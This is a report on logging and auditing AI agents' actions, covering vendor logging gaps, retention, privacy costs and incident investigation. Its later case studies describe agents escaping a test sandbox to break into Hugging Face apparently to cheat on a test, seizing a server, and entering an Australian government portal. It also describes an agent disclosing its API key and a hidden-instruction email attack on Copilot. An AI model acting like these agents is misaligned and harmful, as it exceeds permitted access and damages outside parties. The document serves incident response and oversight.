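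Some tools can use another model to reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues stress that the agent never produced this text, so it is further from the evidence than anything in the original log. A reconstruction may suggest where to look, but it should be labeled as such and kept out of the original entry.

On balance, a deployer that can lawfully keep the model's reasoning should do so, in an optional field with tighter access and probably a shorter retention period than the rest. The reasoning is good evidence of what the model wrote before it acted, and it can provide leads. If the reasoning before the refund mentions £64 and the arguments contain £640, Marta should suspect a mistake in writing the call. If it mentions a customer's message demanding £640, she can look for that message among the results the agent received. Finding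 it there would be much better evidence than the reasoning. No rule should depend on this field, though. Marta should use the amount and approval fields to check whether the refund needed approval and whether anybody gave it.

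## Why agents' actions go unrecorded

Nobody seems to have counted how many deployed agents log each action. The nearest substitute is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), which surveys what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. The sample comprises 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 products for building business agents.

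Ten of the 30 agents showed users a detailed trace of their actions, along with the model's reasoning. Another six summarised the reasoning but gave no detailed trace of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. For many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone could monitor an individual run. They assessed action traces and usage monitoring separately, so an agent can be in both the ten and the twelve.

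These figures measure what developers document about their agents. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, and a developer can keep good logs without describing them. They also asked what users can see, which is different from what the deployer stores. Their entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mentions a summary of the model's reasoning and a to-do list. A programmer can watch both on screen, but the programmer's employer can't tell from either whether a record will exist next week. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries but made substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The index is therefore good evidence that buyers often can't find out in advance what an agent records, but weak evidence of what it does record.

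Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a source code scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They argue that projects without such basic protection are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, and present the count as a lower bound on the problem.

Insecure code is weak evidence of missing logs. A tool that runs any command the model sends can still log each command exactly, while a very secure tool may log nothing. The scanner, which is the research group's own tool, looks for security flaws and doesn't measure logging. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) reports that the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in the group's test set, with 6 false alarms, so many of the 617 findings are probably real. But the six projects include a simulation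 of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning agents, and no commercial products. The findings are some evidence about the security of these projects, but very little about how many deployed agents keep logs.

Individual products are better evidence, because their documentation and outside tests show how particular actions came to leave no record.

### Logging that somebody has to turn on

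Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use language models, can log the full request and response for each supported model call. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this logging is off by default, so an agent's model calls are not logged this way unless the customer turns it on.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can send events to a company's monitoring software through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork sends no data until an administrator enters an address to receive it. Even then, current versions send only metadata by default. To include the text of requests and the arguments of tool calls, the company has to install a second setting on each user's device.

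Suppose the kitchen equipment shop paid refunds through Cowork and had entered an address but not changed the second setting. Marta could see that a tool ran at 18:52 and succeeded, how long it took, and whether the user had approved it, but not the refund amount or the order number. She might not see that it was the refund tool, because Cowork includes the names of MCP tools only when the company has switched on tool details. An administrator who saw many events arriving could easily think the log was complete.

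Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* describes a log of administrative events for companies that build on Anthropic's platform. The log starts when the customer enables it, and earlier activity is unavailable, so enabling it after an incident doesn't help with that incident. It also leaves out users' interactions with the model, so even if a company enabled it before an incident, it wouldn't show what the company's agent did.

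Vendors have some reason to leave logging off, because the customer has to decide where the records go, pay to store them and accept responsibility for any personal data in them. But a vendor can decide where the records go for the customer. When a customer creates an Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and fixing faults in cloud systems, Microsoft sets up a place for the logs and logging starts automatically.

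Microsoft's log records the start and end of every tool call, with the tool's name, input and output. It also records approvals, handovers between agents and every call to the model, and links the events from each request with a shared identifier. This is close to a per-action log, though the documented fields identify the agent and the conversation but not the person who made the request. Logging was easier for Microsoft than for most developers because it builds the agent, runs it and supplies the storage. A small developer whose customers run the agent on their own machines can't do all three, but could still have the agent write to a local file by default.

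### Actions that bypass the log

An action can also go unrecorded when logging is on. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, normally adds an entry to the customer's audit log when it reads a file for somebody. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that some of these entries were missing. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he explains that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot gave him the summary but left no entry in the audit log.

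Korman doesn't know the technical cause. The pattern suggests that a log entry depended on Copilot linking to the file in its answer, not on Copilot reading the file. If so, the log recorded what Copilot told the user rather than what it did. An employee about to join a competitor could have gone through confidential files this way without leaving a record. It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman first found the problem while testing his company's product.

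Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and, as Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports, fixed it on 17 August. It gave the flaw no public identifier and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It explained that the fix would arrive automatically, so customers didn't have to do anything. That policy is reasonable for most software faults, but here customers still have their old logs, and anyone who uses them as evidence needs to know that entries may be missing. Another researcher, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

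Korman thinks the log of any organisation that used Copilot before the fix is probably wrong. He showed that the flaw was very easy to trigger, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how often it was triggered.

Microsoft had a second case in the same months, involving Copilot Studio, which is supposed to log administrative changes to each agent. In Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers made a series of such changes and waited 24 hours for the log entries to appear. No entries appeared for four documented kinds of change: changing an agent's login requirement, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it.

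These are people's actions rather than an agent's tool calls, but they determine whether the agent's later actions are recorded. Somebody with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, turned off the conversation log and published the agent. An outsider could then have questioned it anonymously and extracted its data. Copilot's usual record of a conversation would also have been missing, because it requires a logged-in user. Investigators would have had no record of the data leak or the changes that made it possible.

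Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025. When Datadog Security Labs tested again in November, the ones for login and conversation logging had stopped working reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software and benefits from such findings, but it published the exact events and its test method, so customers can check for themselves by performing a known action, waiting a day and looking for the entry. They should probably repeat the test, since logging that worked in October was unreliable in November.

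### A new product outside the old log

Audit records that a company keeps for one product may not cover the next one, though the company may assume they will. For example, in March 2026, when Claude Cowork was still a research preview, Anthropic warned in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that Cowork activity didn't appear in customers' audit logs, in their data exports or in the Compliance API, which compliance staff can use to retrieve records. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

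Anthropic disclosed the gap, but Cowork was on by default for these customers. A company that had set up records of its staff's Claude chats could therefore have had employees using an unrecorded agent until an administrator read the warning and switched Cowork off. The agent was also riskier than the chats because it could do more.

Anthropic has since closed most of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says the API now returns a transcript of each session, with requests, replies, tool activity and the user's verified identity. This coverage is in beta and requires an Enterprise plan. Customers on the smaller Team plan can use the OpenTelemetry stream, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still warns that the stream doesn't replace audit logging.

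This cause is partly temporary, unlike logging that stays off until somebody turns it on, because vendors release an agent first and connect it to the audit system some months later. But vendors keep releasing agents and new ways to run them, so a company that adopts each new feature immediately may always have some activity that its audit system doesn't yet reach. For example, the beta doesn't cover the version of Claude Code that runs on the web.

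### Records split among several companies

Sometimes all the facts about a tool call exist, but the model's supplier, the software company and the payment company each hold only some of them. Marta has contracts with the software company and the payment company, but she may have none with the model's supplier, which has no obvious reason to answer her questions.

Anthropic's Compliance API leaves out sessions in which the customer reaches Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. A company whose programmers use Claude Code through Bedrock therefore has to look for its records at AWS, where logging is off by default, so it could easily end up with no log from either company. If it turns on Bedrock's log, it gets the traffic to and from the model, which should include the tool calls the model proposed, but not necessarily whether a person approved them.

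Staufer and colleagues describe how control and visibility differ between products. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, lets customers design their own agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. None of the companies has much control over outside tools.

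In their review of research on logging, Wang and colleagues found that existing systems record activity inside a single agent well, but record its interactions with other agents and systems less consistently. A full record of an interaction needs an entry from each side and something to show that the two entries belong together. Most of the systems collect data inside the agent's own software. A few collect it outside, at the tool or the network, and very few do both.

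A record can also lose its link to an action after the agent has finished. Nian and colleagues point out that people copy agents' output into emails, reports and support tickets without the details of how the agent produced it. If Owen pasted the agent's answer into a ticket and the chat is no longer available, the ticket would mention a refund but have no link to the call that paid it.

### Records that expire

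The log of an action may be gone by the time someone asks for it. For Cowork sessions on users' own computers, the Compliance API goes back only 30 days, or less if the customer has chosen a shorter retention period. The customer can save copies of the logs before they expire, but someone has to set that up.

Thirty days is long enough if a customer complains the next morning, as happened with the £640 refund. But if the customer says nothing, the shop may notice only when its accountant checks the quarter's payments, and by then a refund from the first month will be outside the thirty-day window. Slow data leaks can take even longer to discover.

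AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on what regulators require. These periods are sensible, but a misclassified record may be deleted too early. Developers often first see tool calls as debugging output. If nobody reclassifies them when the agent goes into service, the shop will follow its own policy and delete its only record of each refund within two weeks.

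### The case against recording everything

A deployer can have good reasons for not recording everything, though some of these gaps look like oversights. A full log gathers customers' details, business secrets and perhaps passwords in one place, where a single theft exposes them all. It lets managers read what each employee typed, minute by minute. It may break a promise not to keep a client's documents, and it costs money. The company bears these risks and costs every day, but the log helps only if something goes wrong and somebody needs a particular entry. Nobody will ever read most entries, so a deployer might reasonably prefer to limit what the agent can do and keep very few records.

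#### Secrets and personal data

Logs of agents' actions can contain sensitive data. Anthropic warns that the arguments of Cowork's tool calls may include sensitive values, and AWS lists recording credentials and personal data in agents' logs as a common mistake. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-minimisation rules, which bar organisations from collecting more personal data than they need. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists user data in audit records as an open problem.

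The main remedy is redaction, which means removing sensitive text from a log entry. AWS advises redacting entries before they are stored, because afterwards any person or program with access to the log could leak the text. Redaction software is good at finding text with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but worse at finding sensitive details in free text. For example, a customer who writes that the kettle arrived while she was in hospital has disclosed something about her health, and no simple pattern will catch it.

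The shop can avoid part of the problem by storing references instead of content. An entry needs the order number but not the customer's address, which Marta can look up if needed. For longer content, such as the text of an email, the shop could store a hash, as Chen and colleagues suggest, provided the original is kept elsewhere.

Some personal data will remain in the log even after these measures. In Cowork, a company can separately turn off the text of requests, the model's replies and the details of tool calls. According to Anthropic, the events still contain the paths of folders that users connect, and a folder name such as "Redundancies, March" is revealing in itself. Error messages from the model service can also repeat part of the request that caused them. The log therefore needs protection even at its lowest level of detail. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established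 which privacy methods leave enough detail for an audit.

#### Surveillance of staff

An agent's log also records what its users do. It can show when an employee started work, how often they asked for help and how they phrased a question about a difficult customer. Employees who know this may avoid the official agent and use a private account, which the company can't see at all.

Keeping the detail in tiers helps here. The shop could keep a short entry for every call and store the text of requests separately, to be opened only by two named people together and only after an incident. The system should record each time someone opens the log, and a written rule should forbid using the log to judge staff performance. Cowork's default of sending only metadata is a tier of this kind, so the setting that would hide the refund amount from Marta also protects her staff.

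Tiered logging can't remove employees' names from the record. When a company uses Anthropic's own service, Cowork events include the user's email address at every level of detail. A company could replace names with codes and restrict access to the list that matches them, but somebody must be able to open that list to establish whom the agent acted for. Employees also have to trust their employer to follow its own rules, since the employer can change them. The privacy objection is therefore a good argument against storing everything people type, but it can't justify leaving out who made the request.

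#### Promises not to keep data

Some companies use models under zero-retention contracts, in which the supplier agrees not to store requests or replies after processing them. A law firm may insist on this to protect its clients. The supplier would break such a contract by keeping a full log.

However, the contract usually binds the supplier, so a deployer like the shop can keep its own log on its own systems. A deployer that has made the same promise to a client can't log the contents of every document the agent reads, because that log would be the copy the client refused to allow. It may still be able to record the time, the tool, the person, the approval and a reference to the document. Whether it can also keep a hash depends on the wording of the promise. Nobody will be able to use this limited log to reconstruct what the model read or wrote, and the supplier won't be able to help. The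 deployer and the client should agree to this limitation before an incident.

#### Time and money

Recording adds very little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a program that checks each tool call against a set of rules and stores a signed record of it. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. The program is the group's own, and a busy company network might be slower, but the delay could grow several times over and still be small compared with the model's response time.

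The storage a log needs depends almost entirely on the size of each entry. Suppose a large company has 500 agents that each make 2,000 tool calls a day, or one million calls a day. An entry with the main fields and short arguments might take 4 kilobytes, so the log would grow by 4 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes in six months. If each entry also includes everything the tool returned, such as whole documents and web pages, it might take 200 kilobytes, and the six-month total would rise to about 37 terabytes.

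The company can also combine the two, keeping the short entries for six months and the full content for 14 days:

| What the company keeps | New data per day | Stored after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Short entries (4 KB) | 4 GB | 730 GB |
| Full content (200 KB) | 200 GB | about 37 TB |
| Short entries for six months, full content for 14 days | 204 GB | about 3.5 TB |

Assuming storage costs 2 US cents per gigabyte a month, the company would pay about $15, $730 and $71 a month for these three stores once they are full. The software that makes the logs searchable and the staff who look after them can each cost much more than the storage. But a company with enough money to run 500 agents can afford the short entries.

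The combined plan needs less than a tenth of the space of full content, but on the fifteenth day the company can no longer see what a tool returned. It can keep full content longer for the riskiest calls, such as payments and deletions, but deciding in advance which calls those are is difficult because a read that looked harmless at the time may turn out to be the start of a data leak.

Storage costs give the shop little reason not to keep logs. If its support agent makes 200 calls a day, six months of short entries take up about 146 megabytes, which would fit on any office computer.

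## What investigators can and cannot establish after an incident

An investigation of an agent incident has five main steps: detecting that something has gone wrong, scoping the damage, reconstructing the events, finding the cause and notifying the people affected. The steps overlap. Marta would cancel the payment key long before she understood the £640 refund, and she might ring one customer before she knew how many others to ring. Each step uses credentials, inventories and logs for something different:

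| Step | Credentials | Inventory | Per-action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A key in use at an odd hour or in unusual volume | An agent that nobody registered | Calls that break a rule, or many refusals in a row |
| Scope | Everything the key could open | Other agents with the same key or release | What the agent actually read or changed |
| Reconstruct | Which key made each call | Which version ran and what could start it | The order of calls, with arguments and results |
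| Find the cause | Why the agent had this access | Who owns the agent and chose its settings | What the model received and proposed before the call |
| Notify | Who issued the key and can cancel it | Whom to contact about the agent | Whose data the agent read |

An investigator who can't tell what somebody did with a credential has to assume they did everything it allowed. Marta knows that the shop emailed one customer's order history to another. The customer-records server kept no logs, so she can't rule out that the agent read other records that evening, and she may have to warn every customer. If the server had kept a log, she might have to warn only one. Even without a log, a narrower credential would leave her less to assume.

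### The evidence an investigator needs

Finding the cause of an incident takes the most evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation the idea that an accident has a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors, such as the product's training, standing instructions or harness code, are present in every use. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent received on that occasion. Cognitive errors are visible slips in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking an input or choosing the wrong action. The paper's use of "cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

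For the £640 refund, a system factor might be a harness that converts pounds to pence wrongly, which would affect every shop that bought the product. A contextual factor might be a customer's message demanding £640. If the model read £64.00 and proposed £640.00 for no apparent reason, that would be a cognitive error. Several causes can apply at once, and any of these mistakes would have gone through because there was no refund limit.

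An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools to tell the causes apart. Ezell and colleagues want the logs to cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the harness and any filters, because a log of the model alone wouldn't show a later conversion error. The documentation should identify the exact model and product version and list recent changes to both. The tool information should cover what each tool could do, its state before and after the call, any errors it returned, and how the agent got access to it.

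Their examples of access are tools with no access requirements, credentials from the user, credentials from the developer, and accounts the agent creates for itself. The shop's records server has no access requirements, and its mailbox login came from a user. The payment key would need its own category because it came from the deployer, which already had it for another purpose.

Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this information in an incident report: redacted logs, version numbers and basic facts about the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation opens, and setting a longer period from the start for riskier agents, such as those that can make purchases. They also want investigators to be able to rerun an incident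 with the same model version and settings. The shop has neither the model nor its settings, so it would need help from the software company and the model's supplier.

One case study is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found it and Microsoft fixed it. People outside Microsoft know what the attack could do but not exactly why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own request, or it may have recognised the difference and followed them anyway. Those two faults probably need different remedies, so nobody outside Microsoft can say how complete the fix is without the logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

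The evidence list is still a proposal, and the EchoLeak study could only point out what was missing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as nascent in AI safety. Three cases from 2026 give a better idea of how useful each kind of record is, because at least one organisation in each case published a detailed chronology.

### METR's stolen key

In March 2026, somebody stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers had been running agents on a personal cloud machine, with a dashboard that was on the public internet but required a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the dashboard (AI wrote the code with little human checking). The login failed open without warning, so anyone could use the agents for several days.

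An attacker told one of the agents to reveal its API key, as NVIDIA's testers had done in their experiments, and it did. The attacker also added their own login to the machine so they could return. Over three weeks, they used the stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

1. Its staff often run very large evaluations, so they were used to heavy usage and to strange errors from the model suppliers, many of which meant nothing.
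2. Its internal usage dashboard didn't show everybody the requests that a supplier had turned away for exceeding a limit.
3. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and keys of this kind couldn't have a spending limit.

A per-action log of the researcher's agents would not have fixed any of these, because the attacker used the key elsewhere. METR could see at least the total usage, since it eventually recognised that the increase didn't belong to any evaluation. A separate key for each evaluation would probably have helped more, because usage on a key whose evaluation had finished would have looked wrong on the first day.

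Once METR knew about the usage, it traced it to the researcher's machine, copied the disk for examination and replaced every credential on it. It also revoked all the researcher's access and wiped their laptop. METR and its security consultant, Calif, concluded that the attacker had obtained nothing beyond the one key. This conclusion is fairly convincing because it doesn't depend only on the forensic work. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, which limited what anyone could have reached through that machine.

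METR is less sure how the attacker found the machine. It suspects the attacker searched newly registered websites, perhaps using the same sort of public certificate records that Intruder used for its scan. METR has not named the attacker.

After the incident, METR added spending alerts to keys where it could, set up monitoring for unusual key usage, reduced meaningless alerts, and extended its logging of API usage and database queries. It also clarified its rules about putting METR credentials on personal machines and introduced a security review for researchers who want to put an application online. The review partly serves as an agent inventory. A list of METR's own machines would not have included the machine in this incident.

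A second incident, in May, shows how a log can be evidence that something did not happen. Attackers were probing METR's public systems, one of which had a bug that could expose unpublished data. Staff had also put some sensitive data in its database by mistake. METR found that the attackers had made only cursory attempts on the system. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to discover the bug, exploit it and pick out the right files without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This argument works only if the system records failed requests as well as successful ones.

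### The Hugging Face intrusion, seen from both ends

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20.

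#### What Hugging Face could work out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, from several security signals that together pointed to a compromise. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort through such signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, three days after the last agent action the company recovered. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not identify the model behind them.

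The disclosure mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. According to a later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, these events came from the agents' logs on a machine at another company, which they had used as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while it was stopping the intrusion. From them it reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, sorted them into about 6,280 clusters and matched them against its own platform logs.

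Matching the agents' log against Hugging Face's own log made the reconstruction much stronger. An action that appears in both logs is hard to dispute, and an event that appeared only in Hugging Face's log would have revealed a gap in the recovered agents' log. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions, but the total may be higher. It called the recovered log complete in its first post, whereas the later timeline refers to "some of the agent logs".

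The log was so long that a person who spent one minute on each action would need about seven working weeks to review it. Hugging Face had language models analyse it and finished in hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, and the model helped decipher most of them. Other companies would do well to have such a model ready before an incident, as Hugging Face recommends.

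On July 16, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. According to the later timeline, they reached only five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the hacking test, and some operational records about search queries. So after a few weeks the company could say with reasonable confidence what had happened on its systems, but it could not have said whose agents were involved. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the first disclosure the victim's view and credits OpenAI with supplying the missing part.

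#### How OpenAI found out

After reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to July 17, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI, dates it to July 16.

On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Responders traced the activity to agents in the hacking test but had not yet found a link to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, in which it had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's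 servers. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

Each company therefore had a few identifiers that meant little until someone compared them. The comparison would have been harder if Hugging Face had not recorded which credentials it cancelled. The discovery also depended partly on luck. According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered the alert was directed at its own infrastructure and had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not targeted OpenAI's systems that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

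OpenAI could then use its own records to answer questions that Hugging Face could not. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs, some of which passed credentials to others. Most used an unreleased research model, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could tell which model had taken particular actions. For example, it found that a GPT-5.6 agent had read ten protected rows of one dataset.

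OpenAI also knew what task it had given the agents, while Hugging Face had to infer from their actions that they were trying to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which agrees with OpenAI's account of the purpose. But a company that investigates its own agents has an interest in the result. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, and it asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

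#### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a software package server, and saw agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to the same kind of messages, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the server broke down, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the activity that led to Hugging Face began the next day.

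At that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the message exchange or did not realise why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

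The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff could plausibly explain away an alert, much as METR's staff had got used to enormous usage figures. The July 5 discovery is harder to excuse because responders knew by then that agents had administrator control of a real server outside their assigned task.

OpenAI had also given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server, which made the agents harder to tell apart. The company stopped issuing that credential to new workloads on July 5 and 6.

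### The Australian government portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has a website where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. An OpenAI agent got into its non-public files on June 18, 2026, which was early on June 19 in Australia. The agent was doing an internal test in which it had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

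| Australian date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
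| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York, where it is still September 23 | 97 |

Services Australia didn't detect the access at the time. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, which relays Reuters reporting, says the authorities were investigating why. OpenAI found the access when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face intrusion. Of the three cases, this is the best argument for keeping logs a long time, because under a 30-day limit, like the one on some Claude Cowork records, the logs of the June run would have been deleted before OpenAI documented the incident in August.

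Log retention can't explain the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told the government it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted Services Australia's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later. The agency needed only a few working days to confirm the vulnerability, and it had no reason to look for one until it heard from OpenAI.

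The notice then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public, where OpenAI had sent it. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day. An inventory entry naming the portal's owner would have helped, but OpenAI could also have telephoned the Australian government, which has a national cyber security coordinator.

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete the records were, because an incomplete log could also lack evidence of access. A stronger reason to believe the agent saw no patient records is that the portal held aggregate statistics and no individual patients' data.

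The incident's wider scope took longer to establish. Albanese first said three other government websites might be affected. His deputy, Richard Marles, then said the agent's visits to them looked "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But in early October, Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI had admitted one of its models had accessed further non-public government data. Readers should treat the scope given in an early incident notice as a minimum.

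OpenAI has often disclosed incidents late. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, the company discovered some incidents late and chose not to disclose others. Better logs can shorten the delay in discovering an incident, but they don't affect a company's decision not to disclose it.

### Working without the agent's log

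Investigators can establish some facts about an incident without a log of the agent's actions. Hugging Face detected the intrusion from its own security signals. Services Australia confirmed its vulnerability by testing the portal. METR noticed the theft from usage totals and found the source by examining a machine.

Victims' own records are often good enough to establish effects, such as which server the intruder reached or which credential it used. They are also independent of the agent's owner, who may have reasons to give an incomplete account. At Hugging Face, such records were enough to raise the alarm, but reconstructing the detailed sequence of actions depended on finding the agents' logs on somebody else's machine. If the intruder had kept no logs, or deleted them, the account would have been much less detailed.

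Marta could also narrow down which program issued the refund by elimination. She knows that it went out on Monday evening and which key was used, and three programs share that key. If the returns script runs only at midnight, it didn't issue the refund. If the web team can show that it shut its agent down in April, only the support agent is left. She could then ask her three colleagues who was working that evening.

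Elimination requires a complete list of the programs that hold the key. If somebody had copied the key to a fourth program, or a thief had it, Marta would blame the wrong agent. An inventory is therefore more useful when logs are missing. Marta also can't use elimination to find out whether the extra zero came from Owen, the model or the harness, since all three look the same to the payment company.

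The hardest thing for a victim to establish is who owns the agent. Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but couldn't identify OpenAI as the owner until OpenAI got in touch. Operators of public websites visited by unidentified agents usually have far less evidence.

### Why complete logs are not enough

An organisation with good logs may still not know what its agents did. OpenAI had alerts in June and July and a stored record of the Australian run from the moment it happened, yet it learned of the Hugging Face intrusion days after the victim did, and of the Australian intrusion weeks later. In both cases, either nobody had read the information or the people who had read it lacked the authority or context to act.

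More logging can make real warnings easier to miss. Staff who receive a hundred alerts a day, ninety-nine of them harmless, will reasonably begin to ignore them. METR responded to its theft partly by removing meaningless alerts, which is probably just as useful as adding new ones. OpenAI's report includes plans to centralise its incident response so that a warning seen by one team reaches someone who can stop a test.

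Some questions remain open even with a complete log. Ezell and colleagues point out that even OpenAI struggled to explain why a model update in April 2025 had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It had full access to the model and its training records but could only suggest that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Intruders or agents may also alter a log before anyone reads it.

A small deployer may benefit most from choosing a few events that somebody must see the same day. The shop's agent looks up the price of an order before it pays a refund, so the harness could message Marta whenever the refund is larger than the price. She would have heard about the £640 at 18:52 on Monday, while Owen could still remember what he had typed.

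## Tracing an action to an agent, a person and an organisation

The payment company's dashboard ties the £640 refund to a key. That is already an attribution, but only at one of four levels, and Marta needs the others too:

| Level | Question | What could settle it | The £640 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | What access did the action use? | The outside system's log | The shop's payment key |
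| Agent run | Which agent acted, and on which occasion? | A harness log with run numbers | Unknown, because three programs hold the key |
| Person or agent acted for | Whose request was it carrying out? | A separate login for each user, recorded with the call | Unknown, perhaps Owen |
| Organisation | Who has to answer for it? | Contracts, account records, the agent inventory | The shop, as far as the customer is concerned |

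An investigator can know one level without knowing the next. Marta knows the credential and the organisation but not the agent or the person. Hugging Face, by contrast, had a detailed record in July of what the agents did but did not know whose they were.

### Causing an action and answering for it

Several things may have caused the refund. Owen asked for it, the model proposed the call, the harness ran it, and one of them may have added a zero. Responsibility is a separate matter. If Owen typed £64, he helped to cause the refund but did nothing wrong. Marta did nothing on Monday evening, but she had connected the agent to the payment key without a limit on refunds, so she may be more responsible than he is. The shop has to resolve the error with its payment company whoever made it, and may then have a claim against the software company if the harness was at fault.

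A log can establish most of the causes, but responsibility also depends on who had a duty under the shop's rules, its contracts or the law to prevent the mistake. Nian and colleagues point out that research on delegation mostly covers who is permitted to act, and that tracing who caused an outcome when several agents are involved is still largely unsolved.

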